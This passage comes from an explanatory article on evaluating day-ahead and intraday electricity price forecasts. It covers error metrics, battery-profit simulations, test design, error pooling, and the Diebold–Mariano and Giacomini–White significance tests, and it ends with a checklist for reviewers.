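In *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal (2026) found a clear negative relationship between forecast errors and profits. They simulated battery trading on the German intraday market in 2023 and 2024, using every change in buyers' and sellers' orders. Every hour, they updated their forecasts of the distribution of prices over the rest of each trading session.

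The batteries earned less on days with larger absolute and squared errors. Hirsch and colleagues contrast this with the two studies of day-ahead prices, which compare long-run averages for many models.

The findings are compatible because one compares days and the other compares models. Suppose two models both do badly on days when the wind forecast is wrong, and the batteries trading on their forecasts earn less on those days. Errors and profits then move together from day to day, although the errors may not show which model earns more over the year. Choosing a model requires the comparison between models, but the daily relationship can help someone decide how much to trust tomorrow's forecast.

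In the same simulations, using the forecasts raised profits by up to 27% for two-hour batteries and up to 42% for four-hour batteries, but lowered them for one-hour batteries. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that longer-duration batteries are less exposed to a single bad forecast. Profits were also lower when forecasts changed a lot between updates, probably because each change led the battery to reverse earlier trades at a cost. MAE and RMSE do not measure how much a forecast changes between updates.

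### Profit as a replacement for error metrics

Although MAE and RMSE predict profit poorly, Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, warn against relying on simulated profit to rank models instead. Their work concerns forecasts of full probability distributions. A score for such forecasts is *strictly proper* if only the true distribution gets the best expected score. Battery profit is not strictly proper, because many different forecasts lead to the same trades. Hirsch and Ziel add that profit may separate good forecasts from bad ones only weakly, so a ranking could change with the size of the battery.

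One popular trading strategy can reward wrong forecasts. The trader takes a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price from the forecast distribution, and trades only if the market meets both limits. If each limit has an 80% chance of being met and the two prices are independent, an honest forecaster trades on 64% of days. A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty sets looser limits. If these raise each chance to 90%, that forecaster trades on 81% of days and may earn more with a worse forecast.

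A point forecast that is €100 too high in every hour earns a battery the maximum profit but is useless for almost anything else. Simulated profit is a good final test for a company that owns the battery, but a poor general measure of forecast quality.

### Users without a battery

The battery results probably carry over to consumers who can shift their demand. The owner of an electric car or a cold store also wants to find the cheapest hours and does not need the exact price. For them, the daily correlation is likely a better guide than MAE or RMSE.

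They do not carry over to users who depend on the price level. A gas plant operator compares the forecast with the plant's costs, so a forecast that is €40 too high all day could lead the operator to start the plant at a loss. A retailer that sets a monthly budget needs the average price to be right. The daily correlation gives a forecast a perfect score if it orders the hours correctly, even if its price level is wrong. For these users the argument from linear costs favours a forecast of the mean, so RMSE is the more relevant metric, together with a check that the average error is close to zero.

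This is reasoning from costs, not a measured result, because most studies that link forecast errors to money simulate a battery. Maciejowska and colleagues cite one earlier demand-side analysis, by Zareipour, Cañizares and Bhattacharya (2010), which also found that standard accuracy metrics were poor indicators of practical value.

Many companies cannot choose a metric to suit a single use. Maciejowska and colleagues note that companies often buy forecasts from an outside supplier and pass the same numbers to generation, trading and risk management. These departments lose money in different ways, so the best forecast for one may not be the best for the others.

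## Running and reporting an evaluation

In the six-price example, forecast A has the lower mean absolute error (MAE) and forecast B has the lower root mean squared error (RMSE), so an evaluator who picks the metric after seeing the scores can make either one win. Choosing the test period or the treatment of spikes after seeing the scores can also change which forecast wins. An evaluation is therefore more convincing if its author makes these choices before running any model.

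### Decision, target and metrics

An evaluation should start with the decision the forecast will serve, because that determines whether to forecast the mean or the median price. A gas plant operator, who depends on the price level, needs the mean and RMSE, while the median and MAE suit cases where every wrong decision costs about the same. A battery owner should also simulate profits. The evaluator should tell the model builders the target in advance.

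The main metric determines which model ranks best. A second metric, usually MAE if the main one is RMSE or the reverse, shows whether a few large errors drive the result, and a relative score such as relative MAE (rMAE) shows how much the model improves on a naive forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes scoring the same forecasts with several metrics as a sanity check. Uniejewski and Ziel did this for Germany, where their best model had an RMSE of €22.75 and an MAE of €12.45, against €56.66 and €30.66 for a naive forecast that repeats last week's prices, so both errors were about 0.4 times as large. The average signed error is also useful, because MAE and RMSE don't show whether a model tends to forecast too high or too low.

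### A test period of at least a year

Lago and colleagues found that many studies of price forecasting tested models on only four weeks, one from each season. They recommend at least a year, because it is easy to pick four weeks that suit a model and because even a single winter contains both windy and calm weeks. Four weeks are also likely to miss rare events. Four weeks chosen at random have less than an 8% chance of including a particular day, such as 3 December 2026, when the German price reached €994.

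Accuracy can change a lot within a year. The monthly MAE of Pratap's main model for the Indian market ranged from 239 rupees per megawatt-hour in February 2026 to 543 in August. The MAE from a one-month test could therefore have differed by a factor of more than two, depending on the month chosen.

The test period also has to come after all the data used to build the model. Lago and colleagues criticise studies that drew test weeks at random from the whole dataset, because a model can then learn from the days just after the ones it forecasts. They also criticise studies that chose a model's settings, such as the size of a neural network, by comparing options on the test period. If 100 equally good versions have MAEs that vary by 1% through luck alone, the best of them will look about 2.5% better than it is. Lago and colleagues chose the settings for their own networks using 42 weeks of data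 from before the test period.

Models pretrained on large collections of time series need a further check, because the collection may already contain the test prices. In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) tested eight variants of such models on a well-known 2014 competition dataset and on prices from 2025, which are probably newer than the training data. TOTO 1.0 ranked first on the competition dataset and sixth on the 2025 prices. Pan and Ezzat point out that changes in the market could also explain the drop.

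### Refitting the models as in real use

A company that refits its model every morning needs to know how accurate the model is with daily refitting. A model fitted once and tested for four years would forecast the last day with four-year-old coefficients. Lago and colleagues recommend daily refitting, which means 365 fits for each year of testing.

Grivas and colleagues needed up to about two minutes to refit the lasso for one day in one market, and at most three seconds for Boosting with Multiple Testing. If every refit took that long, covering their 1,461 test days in one market would take roughly two days for the lasso and a little over an hour for Boosting with Multiple Testing.

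The test should also use only inputs that were available when the forecast was made. Uniejewski and Ziel forecast at the start of the day before delivery, when the latest complete figures for actual demand and wind output are from two days before delivery. They therefore used closing fuel prices from that day and grid operators' forecasts of demand and wind. Using the actual wind output for the delivery day would show an accuracy that nobody could achieve in practice.

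### Combining the errors into one score

An evaluator has to pool daily RMSEs instead of averaging them. For two days with RMSEs of €10 and €50, the average is €30, but the pooled RMSE is €36. The average is never higher than the pooled RMSE, and the gap widens as the daily RMSEs differ more, so averaging understates the error of a model with a few very bad days.

Averaging hourly forecasts into a daily one lowers the MAE and can change which model has the lowest. In Grivas and colleagues' results for Germany, Elastic Net had the lowest hourly MAE, at €19.8, but its daily MAE of €14.7 was higher than the €14.3 of Boosting with Multiple Testing. The daily MAE is the relevant one for traders of futures that settle against the day's average price.

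MAE also depends on the length of the averaging block. In one set of results in *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026), the most accurate of four basic models had an MAE of 20.1 for four-hour averages and 16.6 for daily averages.

Since the European auction moved from hourly to quarter-hourly prices in October 2025, a forecast's error can depend on which of the two resolutions is used to calculate it. Suppose the four prices in an evening hour are €40, €60, €100 and €160, and the forecast is €90 for each. The forecast matches the hourly average, so the hourly error is zero, but the MAE over the quarter-hours is €40.

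The other trap is weighting all prices equally. In 2025 the auction produced 24 prices a day for 273 days and 96 a day for the other 92, so with equal weights October to December get 57% of the weight in the year's score instead of 25%. Weighting each error by the length of its delivery period solves this, as does averaging the quarter-hours into hours.

Clock changes give one day 23 hours and another 25. Grivas and colleagues filled the missing spring hour with a value between its neighbours and averaged the two prices of the repeated autumn hour. These adjustments barely affect a yearly score. Finding last week's price by counting back 168 hours affects it more, because this picks the wrong hour for a week after each change. That probably makes the naive forecast worse, which improves the model's relative score.

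### Results by hour and season

An overall score can hide the hours in which a model is hardly better than a naive forecast. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) lists MAEs by hour. Its simplest model, which assumes normally distributed prices, had an MAE of 11.7 in the first hour of the day and 23.5 in the twelfth. The naive forecast's MAE was about 26 in both, so the model's rMAE rose from 0.46 to 0.91.

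In the same table, one version of the model had an MAE of 71.0 in the third hour, while the other versions had MAEs between 12.6 and 12.8. The likely cause is a very large error in a single forecast. Averaged over 24 hours, this error would add only about 2.4 to the overall MAE, and a reader could easily mistake the increase for a sign that the model is weaker in general.

The choice of metric can also change which period has the larger error in these breakdowns. Pratap's main model had a lower MAE in the solar hours than in the rest of the day (338 against 463 rupees) but a higher mean absolute percentage error (MAPE, 11.5% against 7.5%), because prices are lower in the solar hours.

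A model that loses less accuracy during price spikes is not necessarily more accurate. When Pan and Ezzat compared accuracy during spikes with accuracy at other times, the deep-learning models lost the least, partly because they were already less accurate in normal hours. If one model's MAE rises from €20 to €40 during spikes and another's rises from €8 to €30, the second model is more accurate in both periods, even though its error rises more.

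Breaking down models' errors by season and hour can also suggest a better forecast. Ziel and Weron, in *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures*, compared models that forecast each hour with its own equation and models that treat prices as one long series. The long-series models did better in autumn. In Belgium the best of them was significantly more accurate in seven hours of the day and significantly less accurate in five. A simple average of the two types beat the better one in all 12 datasets.

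### The Diebold–Mariano test

One model will almost always have a lower score than another, even if they are equally good. The Diebold–Mariano test estimates how easily chance could produce the difference. For day-ahead prices, Ziel and Weron introduced a version that works on whole days:

1. For each day, add up each model's absolute errors over all hours.
2. Subtract one model's total from the other's.
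3. Average these daily differences over the test period.
4. Divide the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of days.

The table applies the first two steps to five invented days.

| Day | Summed errors of X (€) | Summed errors of Y (€) | Difference (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 250 | 30 |
| 2 | 230 | 270 | −40 |
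| 3 | 310 | 300 | 10 |
| 4 | 460 | 400 | 60 |
| 5 | 220 | 230 | −10 |
| **Average** | **300** | **290** | **10** |

Y's MAE is €12.1 and X's is €12.5. The differences have a standard deviation of €38.1, so the standard error is 38.1/√5, or €17.0, and the test statistic is 10/17.0 = 0.59.

If the models were equally accurate, the statistic would approximately follow a standard normal distribution over a long test period and exceed 1.645 about 5% of the time. A value of 0.59 is weak evidence for Y. With the same average and standard deviation, the statistic would be 1.39 after four weeks, still below the usual 5% threshold, and 5.0 after a year, which is another reason to use a long test period.

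The test uses daily totals because the auction sets all of a day's prices together, so a wrong wind forecast causes errors in many hours at once. Treating the 24 hours as independent would overstate the amount of evidence. If the hourly differences within each day were identical, the statistic would be √24 (about 4.9) times too large. Koechlin and colleagues note that daily totals make real differences harder to detect, but accept this to avoid overstating the evidence.

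The differences on consecutive days can also be correlated. If each day's difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.3 for each further day, the true standard error is about 36% larger than the simple formula gives. The statistic of 5.0 would then become 3.7. Statistical software can correct for this. The test also assumes that the average difference and its variability stay the same over time, which is doubtful for a period that mixes the 2022 energy crisis with calmer years.

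A larger improvement in MAE is not always more statistically significant. Averaging Ziel and Weron's two best models improved MAE by 1.30% on an American dataset with 352 test days, but this was not significant. In western Denmark, with 1,459 test days, an improvement of 0.67% was significant, although it was only about 3 cents per megawatt-hour. A significant improvement can be too small to matter, and a test may fail to detect a real one.

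Many studies also run a separate test for each hour. With 24 tests at the 5% level, each of two equally accurate models will appear significantly better than the other in about one hour by chance, or in about five of 96 quarter-hours. For Germany, Grivas and colleagues found Elastic Net significantly better than Boosting with Multiple Testing in six hours and significantly worse in two, but they found no significant difference when they tested whole days.

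### The loss in the test must match the metric

A test on absolute errors compares forecasts by MAE, and a test on squared errors compares them by MSE and therefore by RMSE. For forecasts like A and B, A could do better in a test on absolute errors even though B has the lower reported RMSE.

Lago and colleagues ran their significance tests on absolute errors. The average of their four neural networks was significantly better than every other model in all five markets, including Belgium and France, where the average of the linear models had a lower RMSE. Their tests therefore support the networks only for users who care about MAE.

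A subtler mismatch arises if the evaluator reports pooled RMSE but tests differences in daily RMSE. Uniejewski and Ziel did this, though they pooled the RMSE correctly. Suppose model X has daily RMSEs of €10 and €50 and model Y has €32 on both days. X has the lower average daily RMSE, at €30 against €32, but Y has the lower pooled RMSE, at €32 against €36. Uniejewski and Ziel's conclusions probably hold anyway, because their best model also had the lowest MAE. It is safer to test differences in each day's sum of squared errors, without taking the root.

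### What the Giacomini–White test adds

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two models' average accuracy. The Giacomini–White test also covers whether information available the day before could have predicted which model would do better. In the usual version, the evaluator fits a regression to the daily differences:

today's difference = a + b × yesterday's difference + random error

The test checks whether a and b could both be zero. If b is fixed at zero, it checks only whether the average difference could be zero, as the Diebold–Mariano test does.

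If a is zero and b is 0.5, the two models tie on average, and the Diebold–Mariano test would usually find no significant difference. But after a day on which Y's summed errors were €40 lower than X's, they are expected to be €20 lower the next day, so a forecaster could gain by switching to whichever model did better the day before. A significant result can therefore mean that the difference is predictable without either model being better overall, so the average difference should be reported next to it.

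Lago and colleagues add that the Giacomini–White test accounts for the uncertainty in a model's estimated coefficients. This holds when the model is fitted on a moving window of fixed length, but not when the window keeps growing.

### Why percentage errors break the test

Percentage errors distort the Diebold–Mariano test in simulations by Franses. The test relies on the central limit theorem to make its statistic normal, and the theorem requires errors with a finite mean and variance. Percentage errors have neither when prices can come arbitrarily close to zero.

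The variance is an even worse problem than the mean. In the earlier example of prices spread evenly near zero, with probability f for each €1 band and a typical miss of e euros, prices between a and b euros add this much to the expected squared percentage error:

f × e² × (1/a − 1/b)

Prices between 0.1 and 1 cent therefore add ten times as much as prices between 1 and 10 cents, and each lower band adds ten times as much as the band above it.

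Real prices come in whole cents, so the variance is finite, but a single hour can still ruin the test. If the price is one cent and X misses it by €5 and Y by €4, their percentage errors differ by 10,000 points in that hour. If this day's difference, D, is much larger than all the others, the average over N days and its standard error are both about D/N, so the statistic is close to 1 regardless of the other days. Even if Y were slightly worse on every other day of the year, the test would still favour Y, though not significantly. The odd third-hour result above follows the same arithmetic, with an excess MAE of 58.2 and what appears to be a standard error of 58.23 in the table.

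Squared errors caused no trouble in those simulations, but the random errors there were normally distributed. With electricity prices, one missed spike can account for most of a year's total squared error and push the statistic towards 1 or −1 in the same way. An evaluator who tests RMSE should repeat the test without the most extreme day and report both results.

### Scores from other papers

MAEs from different years are a poor measure of progress. A linear model from Lago and colleagues had an MAE of €3.93 for Germany in 2016 and 2017. Grivas and colleagues report €19.84, about five times as much, for Elastic Net in 2022 to 2025. Both models had an rMAE of 0.43 relative to a forecast that repeats last week's prices, so the MAE rose because prices had become harder to forecast. MAPE is even less reliable for such comparisons.

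A fair comparison therefore means running the rival models on the same prices, with their settings adjusted for that market. Lago and colleagues criticise a study that reused neural networks designed for another market without adjusting them. Significance tests also need the errors for each day, which can't be recovered from two published averages, so Lago and colleagues have released their data, code and forecasts.

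### Checklist for judging an evaluation

Lago and colleagues published a checklist for reviewers that covers test length, refitting, significance tests and open data. Someone judging an evaluation of day-ahead price forecasts could ask:

- What decision do the forecasts serve, and does the main metric match the mean or median that it calls for?
- Does the test period cover at least a year, and does it come after all the data used for fitting, pretraining and choosing settings?
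- Did the models refit as often as they would in use, with only the inputs known before the auction?
- Did every model face the same hours, including spikes and prices at or below zero?
- Which earlier price does the naive forecast repeat?
- Are the scores for quarter-hours, hours or daily averages, and did the author pool squared errors before taking the root?
- If there is a percentage, what is the exact formula?
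- Does the winner's lead hold across hours and seasons, or does it come from a few days?
- Does the significance test use daily totals and the same loss as the main metric?
- Could a reader recompute the scores from published forecasts and prices?
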